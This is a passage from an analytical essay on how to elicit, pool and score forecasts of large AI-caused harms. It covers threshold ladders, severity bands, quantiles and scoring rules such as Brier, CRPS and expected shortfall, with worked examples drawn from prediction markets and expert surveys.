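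| Format | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Threshold ladder | What is the chance that an AI accident kills at least 100 people? At least 1,000? At least 10,000? |
| Severity bands | Divide 100% among these death tolls: 0, 1 to 99, 100 to 9,999, 10,000 or more. |
| Quantiles | Which death toll has a 50% chance of being too low? A 5% chance? |
| Size given the event | If an AI accident kills at least 1,000 people, how many will it kill? |
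| Direct mean | What is the average death toll over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities? |

### Threshold ladders

Manifold is a prediction market where people bet mostly with play money. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* belongs to a ladder of eight questions, with thresholds from 100 deaths to 1 billion. Subtracting each forecast from the one below it on the ladder gives the chance that the deadliest disaster falls between the two thresholds:

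| Deaths in the deadliest disaster | Forecast for the lower threshold | Chance of this band | Expected deaths, minimum | Expected deaths, maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 100 | | 22% | 0 | 22 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 78% | 18% | 18 | 180 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 60% | 24% | 240 | 2,400 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 36% | 7% | 700 | 7,000 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 29% | 4% | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 25% | 7% | 70,000 | 700,000 |
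| 10 million to 100 million | 18% | 2% | 200,000 | 2 million |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 16% | 9% | 9 million | 90 million |
| Over 1 billion | 7% | 7% | 70 million | 574 million |

The minimum column assumes that every disaster only just reaches the bottom of its band. Its total, about 79 million deaths, is therefore a lower bound on the expected toll of the deadliest disaster. For thresholds K₁ to Kₙ with exceedance probabilities P₁ to Pₙ, the bound is

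K₁(P₁ − P₂) + K₂(P₂ − P₃) + … + KₙPₙ

With only one threshold, this is the threshold product.

A ladder alone gives no upper bound, because its last band has no top. The maximum column caps that band at 8.2 billion deaths, roughly everyone alive, and assumes every disaster reaches the top of its band. The resulting total is about 667 million deaths, or eight times the lower bound.

Assuming a shape for the tail gives a single figure between the bounds. If death tolls above 1 billion follow a power law up to the cap, the last band contributes about 131 million expected deaths with α = 2 and 331 million with α = 0.5. These figures are fairly close because the cap is only 8.2 times the top threshold. If the ladder had stopped at 1 million deaths, the bounds would have been about 255,000 and 2 billion, so a ladder for AI harm needs at least one threshold near the cap.

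The middle of a ladder can also show whether forecasters have two separate dangers in mind or one smooth tail. The Manifold forecasts somewhat suggest two dangers, with 42% on tolls from 100 to 10,000, only 20% combined on the four bands from 10,000 to 100 million, and 16% on anything larger.

These markets have few traders, though, and their 7% chance of a billion deaths by 2040 is over three times the 2% chance that LEAP experts gave to a tenth of humanity dying by 2050. The markets are more useful as an example of the method than as an estimate of the danger.

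The ladder's creator, who uses the name Scrooge McDuck, wanted to show how steeply the probability falls as the death toll rises. Scrooge McDuck points out in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that anyone who bets correctly on human extinction won't be alive to collect. This problem is much smaller for thresholds well short of extinction.

Traders bet on each question separately, so their forecasts can contradict one another. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* found that a similar ladder of Manifold questions for 2029 gave a 56% chance of at least 10,000 deaths but only a 55% chance of at least 1,000. The two forecasts can't both be right, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000.

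Every question on a ladder also has to use the same definition of the harm. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* stood at 73%, compared with the ladder's 60% for the same number of deaths by a later date. The two questions define AI's responsibility differently, so they don't belong on one curve. Scrooge McDuck also hadn't decided whether a pandemic from an AI-designed bioweapon would count. That matters most at the top of the ladder, because a pandemic is one of the more plausible ways for an AI disaster to kill over 10 million people.

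The best evidence that ladders work comes from inflation forecasts. In *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, Angelini (2026) used prices from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money on events. If a contract that pays $1 when monthly inflation exceeds 0.2% costs 65 cents, and the contract for 0.3% costs 40 cents, the prices imply roughly a 25% chance that inflation will fall between the two. When inconsistent prices implied a negative probability for a range, Angelini set it to zero and rescaled the rest.

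The ladders contained information that a single forecast would have left out. After inflation came in 0.1 percentage points above economists' forecasts, the market's probability that inflation would exceed 0.3% the next month rose by about 4.7 percentage points. Its average forecast, however, didn't move systematically away from the economists'. These tail probabilities also helped predict which months would have high inflation.

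Angelini had to assume a typical value for the open-ended top band, and notes that the choice affects the mean when that band holds much of the probability. The assumption is fairly harmless for monthly inflation, which rarely jumps to a thousand times its usual level. It is less safe for deaths from an AI disaster, which could jump that much.

### Severity bands

A question with severity bands carries the same information as a ladder with the same cut-offs. Its advantage is that the probabilities must add up to 100%, which rules out the contradiction in the 2029 ladder. But it also has an open band at the top.

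Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI* shows how much that band can matter. The question, which computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote, is about the worst harm that an AI system will cause within three days by 2027. One unit of harm is 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This thinly traded market put 64% on less than 0.1 units, 14% on 0.1 to 0.5, 6% on 0.5 to 1, and 5% each on 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and over 100. (Rounding leaves the total at 99%.)

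The page displayed an expected value of 142 units, or 142,000 deaths if all of the harm were deaths. Taking the middle of each closed band, the first five contribute only about 3 units:

0.64 × 0.05 + 0.14 × 0.3 + 0.06 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 5.5 + 0.05 × 55 ≈ 3.1

The open band therefore supplies the other 139, or 98% of the total. Since the band has a 5% probability, its outcomes must average about 2,800 units, or 2.8 million deaths, to contribute that much. No trader bet on that average. The traders' probabilities are consistent with an expected value anywhere from about 8,000 deaths, if every outcome in the open band killed exactly 100,000 people, to about 410 million, if every one killed all 8.2 billion people.

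Surveys often turn bands into a score and average it, which loses the tail in a different way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the MIT survey that counted more than 1 million deaths as "catastrophic". It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The 272 experts considered 24 AI risks over a five-year horizon, each rating only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels, numbered 1 to 5: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic.

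"AI possessing dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers, would tie in a ranking by mean severity because both averaged 3.49. But the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and the second 16.6%.

The tie arises because each step between levels counts equally in the score. If 4.9 percentage points of probability move from catastrophic down to severe, and another 4.9 move from substantial up to severe, the mean score stays the same. But suppose a substantial harm typically causes 10 deaths (the level covers 1 to 99), a severe harm typically causes 10,000 (the level goes up to 1 million), and a catastrophe causes the minimum of 1 million. The first move then removes about 48,500 expected deaths, while the second adds about 490.

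The difference between these two risks may be partly noise, since the 95% intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap (16.9% to 26.4% and 12.0% to 21.6%). Averaging is a problem either way. A risk that is certain to be substantial and a risk that is equally likely to be negligible or catastrophic both have a mean of 3, but the first would cause at most 99 deaths and the second at least 500,000 on average.

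The study's severity levels have other weaknesses, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. A $50 billion loss falls between levels, because "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion. Permanent authoritarian rule shares the top level with 1 million deaths, although its severity may be closer to that of 100 million deaths. The study reports the probability of each level alongside its means, which at least lets readers apply their own weights.

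### Quantiles

Quantile questions fix the probability and ask for the size. They suit harms that happen every year in varying amounts, such as cybercrime. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP experts how large this figure would become, and the median forecasts were:

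| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The experts also gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more by 2031 if progress is rapid. An insurer or a police force could plan with these numbers far more easily than with LEAP's yes/no forecasts.

They still don't specify how losses are distributed within the worst quarter of outcomes. A lognormal distribution with a median of $70 billion and a one-in-four chance of exceeding $93 billion has a 1-in-100 loss of about $190 billion. A power law through the same two points has an α of 2.4 and a 1-in-100 loss of about $350 billion. Asking directly for the 1-in-100 loss would help distinguish the two.

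For rare harms, ordinary quantiles can miss the tail. If there is a 2% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, and otherwise nobody dies, the median and 95th-percentile death tolls are both zero.

Carlini's question has the same weakness. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) has about 30 questions. Half ask for a probability, and the other half ask for a range that the forecaster is 90% sure will contain the answer. If the range leaves out 5% at each end, a forecaster who agreed with the Manifold traders would put the upper limit at about 100,000 deaths. The range would then exclude all the outcomes that account for 98% of the market's displayed expected value.

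### Size given that the event happens

Survey designers can instead ask forecasters how bad a harm would be if it happened. This separates the probability of passing a threshold from the average loss beyond it. For AI, the average loss is probably the more uncertain of the two. Righetti's model uses his estimate of 2.5 million deaths per engineered epidemic as the average loss.

Metaculus has asked about the size of extreme disasters using two thresholds. Its forecasters gave a 33% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within a five-year period this century, and a 40% chance that AI would be the cause if it did. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* multiplied these to get a 13.2% chance of an AI catastrophe of that size. Metaculus also asked whether such a catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% or more, and the forecast was 50%.

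Without the further question, the lower bound on the average share of people killed in an AI catastrophe is 10%. With it, the lower bound is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 10%, or 52.5%. At today's population, that raises the lower bound on expected deaths from about 108 million to 568 million.

But forecasters disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance of a 95% fall at 15% or less, and another quarter put it at 87.5% or more. A 15% chance implies an average toll of at least 23% of humanity, and an 87.5% chance implies at least 84%.

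The wording has to make clear that forecasters should estimate the average death toll. A forecaster asked how many people an accident would kill might reasonably give a typical toll, which can be far below the average when the tail is heavy. For the hypothetical hazard with α = 0.5, the median accident above 1,000 deaths kills about 4,000 people, while the average one kills about 5.7 million. Multiplying the probability by the median would understate the expected loss by a factor of about 1,400.

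A conditional forecast also goes unchecked if the event never happens, and for the worst events nobody may be left to check it.

### Asking for the mean directly

The most direct way to get an expected loss is to ask forecasters for it. Each gives one number, and nobody has to assume a shape for the tail afterwards.

A forecaster asked for the expected number of deaths has to weight each possible toll by its probability, usually without showing the working. Someone who sees a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance that everyone dies should answer 82 million, although they think a toll anywhere near 82 million is impossible. If they raise the chance of extinction to 2%, their answer should double to 164 million. A forecaster might give a typical outcome instead, and readers couldn't detect the mistake from the answer alone.

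A mean also hides differences that matter for policy. An expected loss of 82 million deaths could come from a 1% chance of extinction or from a disaster on the scale of the Second World War that is certain to happen, and these require different preparations. Asking for the mean directly is probably most useful as a check on a forecaster's ladder. If the ladder implies at least 79 million expected deaths but the forecaster's direct answer is 10,000, the forecaster needs to reconsider either the ladder or the direct answer.

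### Can people judge probabilities this small?

All five formats depend on people's ability to judge small probabilities, and the wording of a question can greatly change their answers. In a public survey alongside the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 912 college graduates gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample saw examples of rare events and gave the odds of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower.

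At today's population, a 5% chance of extinction contributes 410 million expected deaths, while a chance a million times smaller contributes 410. This change of wording affects the expected loss more than any disagreement about the tail index in the earlier examples.

The follow-up changed two things at once, so it can't show whether the odds or the examples mattered more. It also doesn't show which answers were better. Someone who thinks extinction is "very unlikely" may pick 1% or 2% because people don't normally use smaller percentages. But even 1 in 1,000 looks high next to a 1-in-300,000 danger, so the examples may have lowered the answers too much.

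*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may work better than percentages for chances below 1%, which would otherwise need decimals. It also warns that people may think 1 in 700 is a larger risk than 1 in 500 because its denominator is larger. A ladder could avoid this confusion by using the same denominator throughout, such as "out of 1 million", and showing the percentage beside it.

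Asking for many probabilities at once can also distort the answers. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) reports that cancer specialists who marked several probabilities on a single line seemed to space the marks to look neat. When the researchers instead asked them to imagine 100 patients with particular characteristics, they could hardly do it because the cancer was so rare in the Netherlands. Forecasters who give probabilities for eight thresholds on one screen might likewise produce a smooth curve because it looks right. A survey could avoid this by asking about each threshold separately, then show forecasters their whole curve so they can correct any contradictions.

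There is less evidence on numerical ranges. *Forecasting Future World Events* (2022) introduced a separate set of numerical questions for language models because numbers that span orders of magnitude, such as COVID-19 cases, are hard to forecast. Saeri and colleagues found that AI risk experts disagreed most about severity in the tails.

Very small probabilities need an extra check, because the reasoning behind them may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose an argument puts the chance of extinction at 1 in a billion, but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1 in 10,000. The overall chance is then

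0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.0001 ≈ 1 in 10 million

which is about 100 times the calculated figure. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility of a flaw. The answers at the top of a ladder are the most exposed to this problem.

### Pooling forecasts without losing the tail

Even when individual forecasters include the worst outcomes in their estimates, the median across forecasters may not reflect them. Suppose five people estimate expected deaths at 100, 1,000, 10,000, 1 million and 100 million. The median is 10,000 and the mean is about 20 million. If the last person raised their estimate to 8 billion, the median would still be 10,000.

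Medians are popular with good reason because they are less affected by errors and extreme answers. If one of 50 respondents types 40% instead of 0.4%, the mean rises by 0.8 percentage points, which could exceed the whole risk, while the median barely moves. The most pessimistic respondent can also strongly influence the mean, even without special knowledge.

But for expected losses, as with Samotsvety's six forecasts, the simple mean is the correct average if each forecaster is equally likely to be right. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers, gives less weight to high estimates. *Dissolving AI Risk* used it to get a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. According to a critical reader's summary, the same analysis gave a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7%, to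 the overall probability, so it can't be as low as 1.6%.

The simplest way to keep the tail when combining forecasts is to average the forecasters' probabilities at each threshold and calculate the bounds from those averages. Each bound is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so the pooled lower and upper bounds equal the averages of the individual lower and upper bounds. Medians lack this property, and the medians at different thresholds can form a curve that no forecaster believes.

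The choice affects comparisons between surveys too. LEAP reports what the median expert thinks, while Saeri and colleagues report means, which may be one reason why their probabilities of catastrophe are higher. (A much lower threshold for "catastrophe" is another.)

Publishing the spread of individual forecasters' curves would help readers judge how much the mean depends on a few people. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does this for forecasts of when AI will reach certain abilities, with a shaded area for the middle half of respondents' curves. For forecasts of harm, that area would leave out the most worried quarter, who could account for most of the pooled expected loss, so a chart should show their curves too.

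### Asking for evidence for and against

A forecaster may give 25% because the evidence supports that number or because there is hardly any evidence. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that past cases, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. On that view, a stated probability of extinction mostly reflects ignorance.

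To show how much forecasters don't know, Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes also asking them how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The proposal draws on evidence theory, in which "Belief" is the strength of the evidence for a claim and "Plausibility" is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

Lohn gives the example of someone who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Their Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because they know of only one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because they know of only two blank sides. If they assume that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones, the probability is 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility, 3/6, is the share of sides they haven't seen.

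An expert on AI risk could answer in the same way with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. In both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the evidence against a catastrophe is three times as strong as the evidence for it, so both correspond to a probability of 25%. An expert who gives the first answer thinks the matter is well understood, while one who gives the second has almost no evidence and assigns the catastrophe a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%.

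A policymaker might respond to the first expert by deciding whether a 25% risk is acceptable, and to the second by paying for research. But neither expert's answer gives the size of the harm, so the same three numbers could describe an accident that kills 1,000 people or the extinction of humanity.

A survey could ask for all three numbers at every threshold on a ladder. There may be good evidence about accidents with 100 deaths and almost none about accidents with a billion, and the answers would show where evidence becomes scarce. The range for the expected loss would still be wide. If Belief and Plausibility are treated as limits on the probability, the second expert's answer about extinction gives a range of 8.2 million to 8.2 billion expected deaths. Lohn cautions that treating them this way is not always valid when experts conflict.

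## How can forecasts of rare, large harms be scored?

Tournament organisers can score forecasts of rare, large harms by the same rules as other forecasts, but they need hundreds of resolved questions to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. No scoring rule can reliably check forecasts of the far tail. Many questions about AI catastrophe won't resolve for decades, and some never will, so organisers also need substitutes for actual outcomes.

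The best answer to a question about the size of a harm depends on how errors are penalised. The earlier forecaster sees a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance that everyone dies. Their best answer is the median, zero, if the penalty is the size of the error, but the mean, 82 million, if the penalty is the squared error. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, therefore advise organisers either to announce the penalty in advance or to choose one that matches the quantity they want.

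### Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. It is proper if forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. The Brier score is strictly proper, as is the logarithmic score, −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

The two scores treat small probabilities very differently. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%:

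| Penalty | 1% forecast | 0.1% forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier, event happens | 0.9801 | 0.9980 |
| Brier, no event | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Brier, expected | 0.009900 | 0.009981 |
| Logarithmic, event happens | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| Logarithmic, no event | 0.0101 | 0.0010 |
| Logarithmic, expected | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Understating the probability of harm tenfold raises the expected penalty by 0.000081 under the Brier score and by about 0.014 under the logarithmic score. The two scores use different scales, so it is fairer to compare the percentage increases, which are 0.8% under Brier and 25% under the logarithmic score.

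The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who forecasts 0% for an event that then happens. Forecasters can protect themselves by never going below some minimum. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a survey of AI forecasting bots in autumn 2025 found that, among the winners, capping forecasts at a minimum and maximum was the practice most strongly correlated with success. But a forecaster with a minimum of 1% has to give the same forecast for a 1-in-100 danger and a 1-in-a-million danger.

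### How many questions would it take?

After 100 independent questions like the one above, there is a 37% chance that none of the events has happened. If none has, the 0.1% forecaster is ahead on both scores.

The usual test of whether two forecasters differ in accuracy divides the average difference in their scores by its standard error. To get an expected result of two standard errors, the number of questions has to be

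n = (2 × standard deviation of the difference / average difference)²

- Brier: (2 × 0.00179/0.000081)² ≈ 1,960 questions
- logarithmic: (2 × 0.230/0.0141)² ≈ 1,070 questions

If we know that one of the two forecasters is right, counting events is quicker. After 630 questions, we can choose the 1% forecaster if at least three events have happened, and the 0.1% forecaster otherwise. This rule picks the wrong forecaster about 5% of the time if the true probability is 1%, and about 3% of the time if it is 0.1%.

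A platform that resolved 20 such questions a year would need more than 30 years. The questions would also have to be independent, but many questions about AI catastrophe depend on the same few developments.

To encourage honest forecasts, proper scores also require that forecasters care about their average penalty. If only first place wins a prize, a forecaster who thinks an event has a 1% chance can report 0% and, on any single question, expect a 99% chance of beating a rival who honestly reports 1%.

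### Scoring a whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to forecasts of size. It adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. If P_x is the forecast probability that the loss exceeds x, and y is the actual loss, then

CRPS = ∫ (P_x − 1{y > x})² dx

where 1{y > x} is 1 if the actual loss exceeded x and 0 if it did not.

The earlier example had a 90% chance of no deaths, a 9% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of 10,000. A forecaster who gave exactly these probabilities scores 100 × 0.1² + 9,900 × 0.01², or about 2, if nobody dies. If 10,000 people die, the score is 100 × 0.9² + 9,900 × 0.99², or about 9,784. The expected score is 107.

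Suppose a second forecaster leaves out the worst outcome and gives a 10% chance of 100 deaths. That forecast misses 99 of the 109 expected deaths, yet its expected score is only 0.99 higher, which is less than 1% worse. The difference is small because, at every threshold from 100 to 10,000 deaths, forecasting 0% when the true probability is 1% adds little to the expected Brier score.

Organisers can give the tail more weight with the threshold-weighted CRPS, which multiplies the Brier score at each threshold by a chosen weight and adds up the results. A common choice is a weight of 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) explains that this is equivalent to moving all the probability below the threshold onto the threshold and then using the ordinary CRPS.

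Weighting doesn't help much in the example. If only thresholds above 1,000 deaths count, leaving out the worst outcome still makes the expected score only 1% worse. Lerch and colleagues describe another version that adds up logarithmic scores instead of Brier scores. This version would give the second forecaster an infinite penalty if 10,000 people died, because that forecaster had called such a toll impossible.

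Weather researchers already use threshold-weighted scores to compare AI models with physics-based ones. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) notes that a similar weighting of squared errors showed that meteorologists predicted temperature extremes better than automated guidance did. But weather forecasters get new observations every day, and nobody has a comparable record of AI disasters.

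### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasters only after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public about the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Lerch and colleagues use the case to introduce what they call the forecaster's dilemma. If forecasters are judged only when disasters happen, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy.

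They showed this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each made up of a predictable part and random noise. One forecaster knew the predictable part exactly. An "extremist" also knew it but always added 2.5, or two and a half standard deviations of the outcomes.

| Error or score (lower is better) | Accurate forecaster | Extremist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error, all outcomes | 0.67 | 6.96 |
| Squared error, highest 5% of outcomes | 2.12 | 1.61 |
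| Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes | 0.018 | 0.575 |

The threshold-weighted score, which here counted only thresholds within the top 5%, avoids the problem because it uses every outcome. It penalizes the extremist for predicting high values that don't occur.

The dilemma is even simpler with a yes/no question. If forecasts are scored only when the disaster happens, the Brier penalty is always (1 − f)², where f is the forecast, so a forecast of 100% gets the best score. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that exaggeration goes unpenalized when the predicted event doesn't occur, because nobody checks the forecast. A commentator who predicts an AI catastrophe every year benefits in the same way unless somebody also scores the years without one.

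The incentive is reversed for human extinction. Only survivors can score the forecasts, so the penalty for a forecast f is always f², and 0% always scores best.

Even when organisers score everything, a record without disasters can favour the wrong forecaster. In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues drew 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution and used them to compare a bell curve with a better forecast, halfway between the bell curve and the true distribution. As they raised the threshold, the threshold-weighted CRPS favoured the better forecast less often and the bell curve more often. This happens because, when no outcome passes the threshold, the forecaster who gave the smallest probabilities beyond it gets the best score. No AI harm has yet passed a threshold such as a million deaths.

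### Why no score can check the tail index

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no scoring function can make the true tail index α the uniquely best answer, however many outcomes there are. Organisers therefore cannot avoid all these thresholds by asking for α directly.

The proof relies on a property of mixed distributions. If one hazard has α = 2 and another has α = 0.5, any mixture of the two has α = 0.5, even if the second hazard's share is only one in a million. This is because, far enough out, the heavier tail supplies nearly all of the probability.

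- Suppose a score existed that made the true α the best answer. The answer "2" would then have the lower expected penalty for the first hazard, and "0.5" for the second.
- The expected penalty for a mixture is the weighted average of the penalties for its two parts, so it changes smoothly with their shares.
- At some share, the answers "2" and "0.5" must therefore have equal penalties.
- But the true α of that mixture is 0.5, so "0.5" should have been strictly better. No such score can exist.

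Asking for the whole distribution solves only part of the problem. Under a strictly proper score, the true distribution has the best expected score, but Brehmer and Strokorb showed that some forecast with a much heavier tail always scores almost as well. For example, suppose a hazard has a 1% chance of killing more than 1,000 people, with α = 2 above that threshold, which gives 20 expected deaths. A forecaster reports the same 1% chance but gives a weight of 0.001 to a second tail with α = 0.5, capped at 8 billion deaths. This raises the forecast's expected deaths to about 77, but increases the expected logarithmic penalty by no more than 0.00001.

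The theorem assumes that expected scores are finite and that any mixture of two possible distributions is also possible. The logarithmic score could identify α if everybody knew that losses followed an exact power law. But nobody knows this about AI harm, and the beliefs of a forecaster who is unsure whether α is 2 or 0.5 already form a mixture.

A cap on deaths doesn't remove the difficulty, because the same proof rules out scoring an estimate of where the cap lies.

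### Asking for two numbers instead of one

Brehmer and Strokorb suggest that high quantiles and expected shortfall are easier to score because they lie less far out in the tail. Value at risk, the loss exceeded with a stated small probability, is a quantile that organisers can score by itself. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst stated share of cases, is harder to score than value at risk.

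No score for forecasts of expected shortfall alone can always make the correct value the best answer. Expected shortfall here is the average number of deaths in the worst 10% of cases. If one hazard always kills 100 people, and another kills 200 people with a probability of 5% and otherwise nobody, both have an expected shortfall of 100. A score that made 100 the best answer for each hazard would also make it the best answer for an even mixture of the two, because the expected penalty for any answer would be the average of its expected penalties for the two hazards. But the worst 10% of cases in the mixture are 2.5% with 200 deaths and 7.5% with 100, so the correct value is 125.

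Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that organisers can score expected shortfall if forecasters also report value at risk. In the example, the two hazards have different values at risk, 100 and 0, so the pair of answers distinguishes them. One suitable score, for a value at risk v, an expected shortfall e, a worst share p and an actual loss y, is

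(v + max(y − v, 0)/p)/e + ln e

The average of the bracket is smallest when v is the true value at risk, and this minimum equals the true expected shortfall. The whole score is then smallest when e equals the true expected shortfall.

Fissler and Ziegel's result needs only mild conditions, but the expected shortfall has to be finite, which requires a cap when α is at or below 1. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that only joint estimates can be compared, so a survey that collects estimates of expected shortfall alone can't use this result to rank forecasters.

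The bigger difficulty for AI is that a forecaster who greatly underestimates the largest harms could easily have the better score for centuries. Suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 1% chance each year of more than 1,000 deaths. One believes α is 2 and reports an expected shortfall of 2,000 deaths. The other believes α is 0.5, with the usual cap, and reports 5.66 million. Lower scores are better, and in every year without deaths the first forecaster scores about 8.1 and the second about 15.5. In a year with an accident that killed 1 million people, the first would score about 50,000 and the second about 33. But even if the second forecaster is right, an accident that large has a chance of only about 1 in 3,200 each year.

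### Substitutes when a question may never resolve

All of these scores need an outcome, which for a question about 2050 may be more than two decades away.

One substitute, often called reciprocal scoring, is to score forecasters against each other. Organisers split the forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to think carefully, the best strategy is to do the same. This works for any threshold, and even for α, because organisers can calculate each group's median as soon as the forecasts are in.

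However, the method rewards agreement even when the agreed forecast is wrong. A forecaster who believes the probability is 5% but expects the other group to say 1% will score best by answering 1%. Both groups can get perfect scores even if they overlook the same route to catastrophe.

Organisers also have to hide the answers they score against. *The copier line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI and human forecasters, scored worse than they would have by copying the market price they were shown.

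Another substitute is to score forecasts of near-term indicators, such as what AI will be able to do next year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checks one such survey. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, that year, and AI solved one before the year ended.

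But an indicator tests only one step in the argument. In the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic study, organisers can now score the forecasts of when AI would match a team of virologists. They still can't score the estimate of how much such an AI would raise the risk of a large epidemic, let alone how many people the epidemic would kill.

Regularly published loss figures come closer to measuring the size of harm. For instance, the LEAP experts' forecasts of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI can be scored every year. But an annual total doesn't show how the losses are distributed, so I'd rather see forecasts of how many losses exceed each of several thresholds. If AI incidents caused 1,000 losses above $1 million each year and the tail exponent α were 1, there would be about 100 losses above $10 million, 10 above $100 million and one above $1 billion. Forecasters would get useful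 feedback at most of these thresholds within a year.

A loss above $100 billion would still happen only about once a century. With 1,000 independent losses, the range within two standard errors of the power law's estimated exponent, α, is 0.94 to 1.06, which corresponds to one such loss every 50 to 200 years. That range is fairly narrow, but it depends on the same power law holding for losses up to 100 times the largest in a typical year, and on companies staying equally willing to report losses.

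### Does skill at yes/no questions carry over?

A forecast of size is equivalent to a yes/no forecast at every threshold, so some skill should carry over, at least at thresholds that outcomes often pass. Metaculus has some evidence from tournaments in which a team of its ten best-performing bots competed against ten professional human forecasters. In the table, a negative score means that the humans did better:

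| Question type | Bots' score, second quarter of 2025 | Bots' score, spring 2026 | Questions, spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no | −14.8 | −2.51 | 63 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 | 9 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 | 21 |

The bots improved on all three question types, which fits the idea that the types share some underlying skill. But Metaculus warns against relying much on these breakdowns because the samples are small. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that the humans' lead across all question types shrank to 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, which was far from statistically significant.

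These comparisons are also between teams, so they don't show whether the people who are best at yes/no questions are also best at numeric ones. Metaculus could check this by correlating each forecaster's scores on the two types.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that skill extends to heavy tails. A typical numeric question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and that number won't turn out a thousand times larger than expected. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a similar objection to ForecastBench, where AI models have probably caught up with superforecasters. It argues that questions about World Cup goals or July temperatures are unlike those Good Judgment's clients ask about emerging risks with little data. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this argument, but the distinction is real. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked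 Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions, in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Forecasting skill may also be weaker on conditional questions, such as "If an AI accident kills at least 1,000 people, how many will it kill?" Alexander reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The Institute is now using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study the difference. Researchers can replay a game many times from the same saved position and observe the distribution of outcomes, including rare ones. That would let them test forecasts of the tail directly, though only for disasters in the game.

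## How do AI companies' risk thresholds and AI laws treat the size of harm?

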